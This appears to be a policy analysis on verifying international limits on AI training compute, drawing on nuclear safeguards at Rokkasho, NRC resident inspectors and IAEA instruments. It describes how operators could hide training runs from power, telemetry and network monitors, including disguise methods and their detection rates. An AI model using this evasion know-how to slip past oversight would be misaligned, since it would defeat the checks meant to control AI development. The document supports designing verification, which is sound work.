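| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 260 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Ten days | 219 kg | 2.2 kg | 7 kg |

An account every ten days seems to be enough, but the table leaves out errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant. Kuperman and colleagues report a 6% uncertainty for the detectors that measure plutonium powder in Rokkasho's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where the powder is processed. If the boxes held 100 kg, that error alone would be 6 kg.

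Frequent accounts also do little to detect protracted diversion. If an operator removed 8 kg evenly over a year, each ten-day account would be short by only 219 grams, a tenth of its standard error. Adding up the accounts for the whole year doesn't help if their errors are mostly in the same direction.

At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, such discrepancies built up without anyone suspecting a diversion. By January 2003, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel it had received since 1977. Japan soon reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities, by attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know those figures so precisely.

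Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that everyone involved at Rokkasho knew from the start that measurements could not reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium. The IAEA therefore added a program to check that the plant was operating as declared, in addition to looking for missing plutonium.

### A continuous watch, mostly by instruments

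Much of the plutonium moves through Rokkasho as a liquid. Instruments measure the pressure in the tanks, and software uses the readings to calculate the liquid's volume and density. The software compares each transfer with a reference pattern and checks that the receiving tank gains what the sending tank lost. If 500 liters left one tank and only 480 reached the next, the software would raise an alarm.

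The 12 most important tanks have separate, highly accurate instruments for the IAEA and the Japanese inspectors. For 80 others, inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's sensors. The plant also has 142 neutron detectors on its glove boxes, and about 70 cameras. Altogether, it has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems.

At earlier plants, inspectors did more of the monitoring themselves. At Karlsruhe in West Germany, which produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, IAEA inspectors were on duty or on call at all hours. Pens recorded the state of the plant on moving paper charts, so a trained inspector could see at a glance what was happening. At Tokai, one inspector worked each of the three daily shifts whenever the plant was running, and others joined for the monthly inventory check.

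The IAEA's limit on inspection days would allow a large staff at Rokkasho. At 8,000 effective kilograms, the limit is 30 × √8,000, or about 2,700 person-days a year, enough for seven inspectors a day. But Rokkasho is far from Vienna and the agency's regional offices. Ehinger and Johnson say this required heavier use of unattended instruments, whereas a plant easier to reach might rely more on people.

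Inspectors are still supposed to take random samples and visit selected parts of the plant at short notice. Ehinger and Johnson consider well-trained inspectors' observations on site more valuable than any of the instruments. They found that reviewing camera images took inspectors a great deal of time, even with better software. Unattended equipment reduces the need for night shifts, but people still have to review its data and repair it.

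A leak at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, showed how slowly people can respond to good data. In 2005, the plant's operator discovered that liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from a broken pipe. The loss had gone unnoticed for about eight months, although the operator and Euratom inspectors had said near-real-time accounting was fully operational. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the operator's accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March, but it took another month to find the leak.

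### The shared laboratory

Instruments can't replace all chemical analysis, and a large plant produces too many samples to ship elsewhere for timely analysis. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory inside Rokkasho since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Inspectors get results sooner there, and they can analyze larger samples and return the leftovers to the plant.

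The operator's equipment draws the samples into small containers, which travel to the laboratory through air tubes at 20 meters a second. The inspectors' sensors track and time each container, so a detour would show up as a delay.

Kuperman and colleagues object that sharing a laboratory with the operator could allow tampering. Ehinger and Johnson say the IAEA shares it with the Japanese state, not the operator. NMCC, Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, says it and the IAEA analyze the samples separately and reach their own conclusions. This answers part of the objection, but the IAEA is there to detect cheating by the state, so a laboratory shared with state inspectors also needs protection against tampering.

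The fallback is weaker. If the laboratory becomes unavailable while the plant is running, inspectors would use the operator's own laboratory, according to *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*.

### Rokkasho in 2026

This system has never monitored the plant in commercial operation. Construction began in 1993, and tests run by the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, from 2006 to 2008 revealed problems with turning the waste into glass, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) recounts. The operator has since postponed completion repeatedly, and Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 delays by May 2026.

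The official target for completing the plant is now the end of March 2027, but the governor of the region says completion "will definitely be delayed". The operator finished explaining its design to the regulator in June, more than six months late, and still needed three to four months to prepare a corrected application (埼玉新聞, *再処理審査で原燃説明終了*, 2026). The plant was still unfinished in September (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

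The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) says the operator expects to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. Even at that lower rate, a 1% error would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities.

### Who pays and who measures

The United States spent about $44 million on monitoring the uranium deal in fiscal years 1994 through 1998, including about $15 million on visits and the Novouralsk office. Monitoring visits began only in 1996, so access to four plants cost roughly $6 million a year. The post at Votkinsk cost much more, at $10–20 million a year. The United States was also buying the uranium, which gave it influence that inspectors seldom have. It could offer an advance payment in return for better access, or refuse a cylinder.

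At Rokkasho, the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator shared the cost of developing the safeguards system. NMCC's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff, including 30 inspectors and 40 chemists, and a budget of about $30 million a year. These figures cover NMCC's work across Japan, so they are only a rough guide to what a resident laboratory and inspection staff might cost.

Inspectors in both countries depended on the operator for some measurements. At Novouralsk, Russian technicians handled the samples and detectors, while the Americans watched them and relied on their own seals. At Rokkasho, inspectors use the operator's sampling system and many of its sensors, and have to prove that nobody has altered the data.

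A group of experts from five countries recommended sharing equipment at Rokkasho to save money and space. Sharing turned out to be difficult and expensive because most of the systems had few protections against tampering, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The IAEA gave up its plan to share one instrument for measuring waste drums because it couldn't justify the expense of securing the instrument. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible.

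They also advise that the operator should submit its figures before it or the state can see the IAEA's measurements, as with the sealed mailbox at Westinghouse.

### Accounting for computation

The problem with Rokkasho's percentages would also arise at a large data center. Suppose inspectors account for all of a site's computation every 30 days, with a standard error of 1%. The table uses the same speed per chip as before, with every chip in use.

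| H100-equivalents | Computation in 30 days | Standard error | Smallest hidden amount inspectors can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 100,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Inspectors could barely detect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the smallest site. At the site with 100,000 chips, a run would have to be almost nine times as large for them to notice it reliably. Daily accounts there would reveal 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work if it were all done in one day. But an operator who spread the run over a month would use only 0.4% of each day's computation, which is less than half the standard error.

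At a data center, most of the uncertainty would come from jobs that inspectors could not verify. Measurement error would matter less because electronic counters, if inspectors can trust them, can add up operations much more precisely than anyone can measure plutonium in a pipe. If inspectors could verify 99.99% of the computation at the 100,000-chip site, the unverified remainder would be about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a month, too little for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within the month. That would be a very high standard for a site with thousands of customers.

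Where a data center's totals aren't precise enough, inspectors would also have to check its operation, as the IAEA plans to do at Rokkasho. The operator would declare which groups of chips were working together and on what. Inspectors would use instruments to check for traffic or activity that didn't match the declaration, much as the software at Rokkasho checks for liquid that leaves one tank and doesn't arrive in the next.

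Resident inspectors would be useful because they could respond to an alarm within minutes, choose servers to check and watch repairs, though they couldn't recognize a training run by looking at the racks. They would need the right to do these things as often as necessary. A team that lived at the site but could take only four samples a year would add little to a good schedule of random visits.

An AI data center's counterpart to Rokkasho's laboratory could be a locked room where inspectors use their own chips to rerun parts of declared jobs, without sending model weights or customers' data off the site. The room would need spare equipment so that inspectors would not have to rely on the operator's machines if something broke down.

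All this would have to be designed into the building. The IAEA began preparing for Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction, and still found design changes very difficult because the operator had already signed contracts. When tests showed that metal sleeves inside an important tank were distorting the pressure readings, the operator had to cut the sleeves out at great expense. Data centers that grow as fast as Colossus 2 leave no time to negotiate design changes at each site. An agreement would need standard designs for instruments and inspection rooms before builders started work.

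Negotiators should also be wary of accepting an early gap in monitoring like the one in the uranium deal. Each unmonitored shipment still removed enriched uranium from Russia, so the United States gained something by not waiting for monitoring to start. An unmonitored month at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would bring no such benefit, and would be long enough for about 260 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

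## Staffing a resident post and keeping it independent

Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about six people. A week has 168 hours, so 4.2 people working 40 hours each could cover it if none of them took a day off. The table subtracts illustrative allowances for absences.

| | Hours a year for one inspector |
|---|---|
| Paid time, 52 weeks of 40 hours | 2,080 |
| Leave, sickness and public holidays, 6 weeks | −240 |
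| Training, 4 weeks | −160 |
| Travel and handovers, 3 weeks | −120 |
| Time on duty | 1,560 |

Staffing one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or 5.6 people at 1,560 hours each. A working group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, counted 1,500 hours of inspecting a year for each full-time inspector, according to RadWaste Monitor. At that rate, the position needs 5.8 people, or 6.2 if three daily shifts each overlap by half an hour.

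A large data center would need several positions. Suppose one inspector watches the instruments, one checks the gate, and a pair is free to go to any server. At the NRC's figure, those four positions would take about 24 people. A team leader and five technicians and interpreters on ordinary hours would bring the total to 30, which was also the limit on each side's inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna.

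However, that limit applied only to people at the post, and an inspectorate can employ more people than that. If inspectors work 12-hour shifts seven days a week, four positions need only eight people on site at a time. But each of them would work a year's 1,560 hours in about 19 weeks, so the inspectorate would still have to employ as many people as before.

### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

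The NRC's resident inspectors work mostly on weekdays, so the program needs far fewer people than round-the-clock coverage would. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, counts 119 residents at 57 locations. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours at each location would take more than 330 people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* dates the first pilot to 1974. By 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident, every operating nuclear site in the country had a resident.

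Resident inspectors at nuclear plants watch work in the control room, read operators' logbooks, observe tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns, according to the NRC. They are also the first to assess an accident. Federal regulations give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the plant to announce that an inspector has arrived. Residents at a data center would need the same access and the same ban on announcements, because an operator can stop a computing job in seconds.

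The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. At least one inspector should be there during normal working hours, and the site should go no more than three working days without one. Inspectors also have to spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the operator can't predict. There are about 5,600 night and weekend hours in a year, so this minimum covers less than 1% of them. If inspectors split the 50 hours into ten five-hour visits, a three-hour training run at a random time outside working hours would have less than a 2% chance of overlapping with a visit.

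The schedule makes more sense for reactors, where a problem such as a corroded valve will still be there after the weekend. NRC inspectors also choose what to check by its importance to safety rather than at random. This is efficient when the main worry is carelessness, but an operator who wants to hide something can work out which equipment inspectors are likely to skip.

A small resident office is easily left short-staffed. After the NRC reduced the number of residents per site, its regional offices had trouble in 2002 keeping sites covered and finishing the required inspections, as the NRC reported at the time. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices were still less than 90% staffed in 2025, although this was an improvement on earlier years. In an office of two, one job left empty for about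 ten weeks brings the year's average down to 90%.

Inspection hours can also fall while the number of residents stays the same. In March 2026, the commission adopted changes that, together with other savings made or proposed, cut the hours of its basic inspection program by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The rule of two or three residents per site did not change. An AI agreement that fixed only the number of residents would allow similar cuts in inspection hours.

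Meat inspection has stricter attendance rules, and commercial slaughterhouses in the United States may not operate without government inspectors present. According to the NRC comparison, there are more than 6,500 federal food inspectors. American banking regulators also station examiners at the largest banks, and senior examiners who leave the regulator must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw.

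### Sympathy with the operator

Resident inspectors who spend years beside a plant's staff may start to see problems the way the staff do. Economists call it capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The NRC worried about this from the start because the original plan put only one inspector at each site. In its early plans, the agency called for mature, experienced inspectors, limited tours of duty, a stronger code of conduct and frequent contact with supervisors, but described a second resident as the best protection. It also discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees.

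From 1997 until September 2025, an NRC resident inspector could stay at one site for at most seven years; the limit is now ten. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, explains that the old rule made the job harder to fill by forcing inspectors to move at least every seven years. The NRC's staff concluded that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity, according to the agency's internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025).

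None of this shows how long an inspector can stay at a site and remain objective. The NRC changed the limit to solve a staffing problem. Other agencies it consulted had no concerns about objectivity, and one of them, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, dropped its limit in 2022. But an agency that has lost its objectivity might have no concerns either. A better test would compare how many violations similar inspectors report in their first and later years at a site.

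There is some evidence on the drawbacks of rotating inspectors. Using administrative data on American nuclear plants, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. They estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, which they value at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry. An earlier version of the paper reported more safety incidents at the distant plants, even though resident inspectors monitor every plant daily.

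The effect on scores is small, and the NRC did not assign inspectors at random. Remote plants might also have more trouble hiring good staff of their own. Still, the study supports moving inspectors between sites instead of dismissing them after a fixed term, because much of what they have learned will be useful at the next site.

Handovers also take staff time. The NRC (2026) normally plans for about three months of overlap between incoming and outgoing residents at nuclear fuel plants. For a post of six people, that would add about 2.5% to the staff needed if tours last ten years, 8% if they last three years, and 25% if they last one. Three-year tours therefore seem manageable for an AI inspectorate. The NRC also requires its fuel-plant residents to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, which takes even less staff time and gives them something to compare their own site with.

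Rotating residents does not protect them from pressure by their own managers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed violations found by inspectors at nuclear plants. It did not substantiate the complaint, but the supervisor and at least one inspector had sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation. Residents at a data center should be able to send their findings directly to the inspectorate's headquarters, with their supervisor's objections attached, so that no single manager can suppress a finding.

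The risk that inspectors become too sympathetic to the operator depends on who employs them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) analyzed verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two states used inspectors from the other side 95% of the time, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. An American inspector posted at a Chinese data center is unlikely to become too sympathetic to its operator, but the operator has more reason to fear spying. With neutral inspectors, sympathy is the bigger danger. Teams of mixed nationalities can reduce both risks, as long as two inspectors friendly to the operator never share a shift.

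### Spying on weights, code and customers

A resident inspector could learn far more than a visiting one. Even without opening a file, someone who watches a site for a year can work out when the developer trains new models, how often the equipment fails and which customers are growing. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and they list leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

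In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) accept much more exposure of company secrets. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They answer the objection about espionage by arguing that states can already steal these secrets easily, because employees change jobs, foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can break in.

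This is a fair point about companies with weak security, though it would become less convincing if they improved their security. It also doesn't help a hospital or government agency whose data is on the same machines. Inspectors checking a limit on total computation don't need most of this access anyway. They need to know what each group of chips is doing and how much computation has gone into each model.

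Managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors may see, has to treat each kind of secret differently:

| Secret | How much an inspector would have to take out | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes | Ban personal devices and limit outgoing data |
| Training methods and code | A few pages, or a good memory | Let software compare the code with the declaration, so that inspectors see only the result |
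| Customers' identities and data | A name | Replace names with code numbers and keep the key under joint seal |

Weights are the easiest to protect. If residents could send out only one megabyte a day, they would need more than 1,800 years to send out the 671-gigabyte model described earlier. A training method is much harder to protect because an inspector can remember it.

Splitting duties between two inspectors would help protect the host's methods. One could examine detailed records in a room with no outside connection, while the other sends reports but sees only the conclusions, such as "200 servers, three hours, unexplained." Stealing a method would then take both inspectors working together, at least until the first goes home with what they remember. The host would therefore have to accept some leakage or keep its most valuable code out of the room.

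Escorts can stop inspectors from wandering or photographing equipment, but they are expensive and can hinder inspections. Keeping one escort on call at all hours takes another six people on the host's side. An escort who knows in advance which servers the inspectors want to see could also warn the operator, so inspectors should choose servers at random after they reach the hall.

### Scarce skills and high pay

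Many of the people who could recognize a disguised training run work for AI companies. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000–3 million. They add that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would lose people to much better-paid jobs, possibly at companies they had inspected. It would do better to copy the NRC, which limits only how many years an inspector spends at one site.

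Inspectors' salaries are small compared with the cost of a data center. Paying the 24 inspectors in the earlier example $500,000 each would cost $12 million a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s are worth about $3.1 billion. The annual salaries would be 0.4% of that, or 2.3% if each inspector earned $3 million. Governments might find such high salaries politically embarrassing, but they could charge the cost to the operators.

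Hiring enough experts may be harder than paying them. A hundred such sites would need 2,400 inspectors, but most of them could be technicians who check seals, equipment and alarms, while a central team of specialists handles the difficult cases. Keeping ten specialists on duty at all hours would take about 60 people, far fewer experts than if every inspector at every site had to be a top engineer. This only works if the residents can send the specialists enough detail to judge a suspicious job, and restrictions meant to prevent espionage make that harder.

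### Expulsion

A host can expel inspectors at any time, and it would probably do so when a prohibited run was ready to start. Russia's refusal of New START visits and the long absence of inspectors from Iran's damaged nuclear plants show how little an inspecting body can do when it loses access. At a large site, a prohibited run could finish within hours of the inspectors' departure.

If a government expels the inspectors, the best response is to treat the expulsion as a warning. Other governments wouldn't have to prove that a run was under way, because the agreement could ban operating the chips without inspectors, as is done with slaughterhouses. Satellites and electricity data can probably show whether a large data center is running at all.

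Other countries still have to respond once an alarm is raised. Choussat and Khoja argue that if a country refuses or revokes access, others could slow its AI development with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Export controls take months to have an effect, so they might deter a country from expelling inspectors but could not stop a training run that followed the expulsion. Sabotage could work faster, but Choussat and Khoja warn that retaliatory sabotage might grow into a wider conflict.

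Hosts can also empty a post slowly by refusing visas or objecting to one inspector after another. A six-person post that loses two people can cover only about two-thirds of the week. The agreement should therefore count a post as closed once its staff falls below a set minimum, whatever the reason. If inspectors have to leave for an innocent reason, such as an epidemic, the site could keep running for a few days as long as the inspectors' own instruments were still working and sending data.

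### Terms to settle before anyone arrives

The agreement should set the number of inspectors allowed on site and the length of the approved list they are drawn from. A post with 30 people needs a list of more than 30 names, so that the inspectorate can replace someone who falls ill without new talks. The host may need to reject individuals, but it should do so when it receives the list. If it later wants an inspector to leave, the replacement should arrive first.

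Inspectors need immunity from arrest and from searches of their papers, much as diplomats have. Otherwise, a host could detain an inspector who had seen something suspicious. Immunity also protects inspectors who spy, so the host needs the right to have an inspector removed without proving a crime.

The post should have its own connection to headquarters. The host could read outgoing messages to check for secrets, but should have no power to delay them. The post would send a short routine message every hour, and headquarters would treat a missing message as an alarm until someone at the post explained it.

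A list of permitted equipment should cover instruments, software, spare parts and the procedure for updates, and both sides should examine a sample of each device before the limits take effect. The floor plan should mark the computer halls, network rooms, loading docks and power equipment as open, and offices where developers write code as closed. Closed rooms still need some check, because an operator could put chips in them. Inspectors could measure the electricity and cooling a room receives, or look inside once, after the staff have covered their screens.

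Disagreements will come up anyway, so the agreement needs a standing body that can rule on them within hours and includes engineers whom both sides accepted in advance. The CargoScan dispute took most of a month to settle, which would be far too long to keep a data center's chips idle.

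## Instruments that keep watch between visits

Instruments can monitor a site when no inspector is there. At nuclear plants, seals, cameras and sensors give the IAEA "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets inspectors account for the time between visits. If inspectors measured the contents of a store in March, and the record shows that nobody has opened it since, they don't have to measure everything again in April.

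The IAEA could not cover its sites without these instruments. According to its figures from a 2021 meeting, it did 13,612 days of field work at 1,314 facilities and other locations, or about ten days each. The same figures include 24,800 seals, 1,563 surveillance cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities. By June 2025, the agency had about 55,600 pieces of equipment of all kinds, which had cost more than €259 million, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

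A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or cabinet, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Inspectors had to send the older type to headquarters for checking, but they can check a newer type on the spot. At some storage sites, a laser curtain detects anyone who enters, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. At seven Canadian facilities, the agency can now use trained software to review camera images faster. Some instruments send their data straight to the agency's offices, where staff can notice early if an instrument is deteriorating.

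In Ukraine, such instruments have helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching. Worldwide, the agency's surveillance, measuring and sealing systems worked in more than 99.9% of uses. Data centers might need even more reliable instruments, because one that was off for 0.1% of the year would miss almost nine hours, long enough for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

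### What Iran's missing records cost

In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticized Iran for not cooperating with an investigation, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Some of the cameras had watched workshops that made centrifuge parts.

The agency began putting cameras back in 2023, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported, but they could record only what happened afterward. The IAEA has since said it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made while the cameras were gone. This gap is serious because Iran could use unrecorded centrifuges in a secret plant.

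The attacks of June 2025 then stopped inspections altogether. By November, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). But in June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran that February. The agency had been unable to check the declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, and the check was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", according to a Board text from the IAEA (2026). Before the attacks, the IAEA had put the stock of highly enriched uranium at over 400 kg. If it was all enriched to 60%, it contained 240 kg of uranium-235, or almost ten significant quantities.

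If inspectors regain access, they can measure whatever uranium they find, but they can't observe what happened in the centrifuge workshops while they were away. A gap in a data center's records would also be permanent.

### Candidates for data centers

| Instrument | What it records | Who holds the record | Maturity in 2026 | What inspectors still do in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | People and equipment moving through the site | The inspectorate, or both sides | Routine at nuclear sites | Check camera positions and seals, review footage |
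| Power meters and current probes | Electricity use of a site, rack or chip | The inspectorate | Simulations of whole sites, laboratory tests on single chips | Install, seal and test the meters |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of the data on the cables | The operator keeps the data, the inspectorate keeps the fingerprints | Designs | Confirm that no cable bypasses a tap, choose samples |
| Re-running declared work | Whether past jobs give the declared results | The operator supplies the data, the inspectorate keeps the result | Designs for a secure system | Choose samples, guard and test the equipment |

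Cameras can't show what a chip is computing, so they would mainly protect the other instruments. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the cables of the inspectors' devices, and everyone who enters, including which equipment they touch. Inspectors would occasionally check randomly chosen samples of these devices in person.

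### Finding training in a site's power use

Large training runs leave a pattern in a data center's electricity use. About once a second, the chips stop computing to exchange results, and their power use falls by roughly 30%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a meter on the site's power supply could detect this pattern.

The rhythm drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their software splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each one. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

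They tested this on simulated sites that each used 90% of their AI power for one job, either training or inference, and the rest for small training and fine-tuning jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the method detected at least 96% of unconcealed runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler search for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

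Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only one hid a large share of the five-minute windows from this method, up to 73% in its strongest form. Real runs last much longer than five minutes, so the researchers combined the windows into a running test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. This test flagged 44% of the hardest runs to detect within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long monitoring continued.

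In small tests, the operator needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same training result with the disguise. The form hardest to detect needed 93% more, and adjusting the training settings reduced that to 81%.

If disguising a run made it take 93% longer, a 12-day run would last about 23 days, and the chance of catching it with 12 random visits a year would rise from 33% to 53%. But a disguised run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish in less than six hours, and by then the test would have flagged no more than about three-quarters of such runs.

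The running test would keep false alarms manageable. If inspectors started a new one every day at each of 100 sites, they could expect about 37 false alarms a year across all the sites. Testing each window separately, with a 1% false alarm rate, would produce about three a day at each site.

The main limit Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge is that they had no measurements from a real site, because companies keep such data private. They based the simulated training on published measurements but had to design the simulated inference themselves. They used a model of only 30 million parameters to measure how much extra computing concealment requires, and they don't know whether the result would hold for leading models. The method also covers only training in which the chips work in step, at a rhythm within the range it searches. Equipment that smooths a site's power use, which an operator might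 install to protect the electricity grid, could remove the signal before it reached the meter. Inspectors might then need another meter closer to the chips.

The meter also detects a rhythm, which is not proof of training, so large batches of inference could set off a false alarm. If an agreement permits small training runs, the meter could detect those too, but it would not show how much computation they used.

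### Measuring individual chips

Two other teams took their readings from real chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters built into Nvidia chips, which report figures such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Both teams trained software to recognize AI training from these readings.

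| Study | Readings | Test data | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own counters, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Inspectors' probe, 10 million times a second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
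| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter, 20 times a second | Simulated sites | At least 96% detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | 87% detected within a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each team tested different work and disguises. The built-in counters add no measurable load, but an operator who controls the software could report false figures, so Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on tamper-resistant hardware. The probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspectors, but it requires physical access. Gargiulo and Kulp think it probably also requires continuous monitoring on site.

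Large runs may be easier to recognize than these single-chip results suggest. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips, partly because the traffic between chips revealed it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge.

An instrument could avoid that problem by checking whether a chip is doing its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught software to recognize an H200's current during declared inference and idle time. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing prohibited training, although it had been given no examples of such training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

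In Kimpson's test, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for groups of chips that raised alarms together. The test covered only one chip and one small model, and an operator who serves many models would have much more work to declare and record.

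The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the software may later miss training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and later run known training jobs to see whether the software reacts. When the reference came from a single day, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

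### Keeping a record of the work itself

None of these detectors can show how much computation has gone into a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that total energy use can't show this on its own either, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format and the data. On an Nvidia A100, that energy ranged from less than 1 to almost 20 picojoules.

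In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and measure its energy use, the figure would fall to 34%, or to 5.9% with further assumptions. But they would need to know the clock speed at which the chips originally ran, and no method for establishing that is ready to deploy. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, even 5.9% would be at least 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, or 15 times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

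Network taps could provide a more informative record. A tap copies the data passing through a cable and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. In Cankaya's design, the operator stores the data and the inspectorate receives only signed hashes. Inspectors can later demand the data for any period and check it against the hashes. Like the sealed mailbox at Westinghouse, the hashes commit the operator to a record before it knows which parts inspectors will check.

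The position of the taps determines what they can record. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. This should make it very hard to smuggle out a model, but the taps would not record traffic inside the group during training. Taps between servers would capture more, though Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they can still miss traffic that stays at a lower level of the network. Baker and colleagues think tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult.

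The technology is still at an early stage. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people where participants were still planning small demonstrations of taps and secure computers for checking the data.

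Those computers, in a sealed room on site, would re-run a random sample of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. The table shows how many samples inspectors would need for a 90% chance of including part of a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each sample is one minute of work on one eight-chip server, and the site runs at the speed assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Run's share of a month's computation | Samples needed | Time to re-run them on one server |
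|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 59 | 1 hour |
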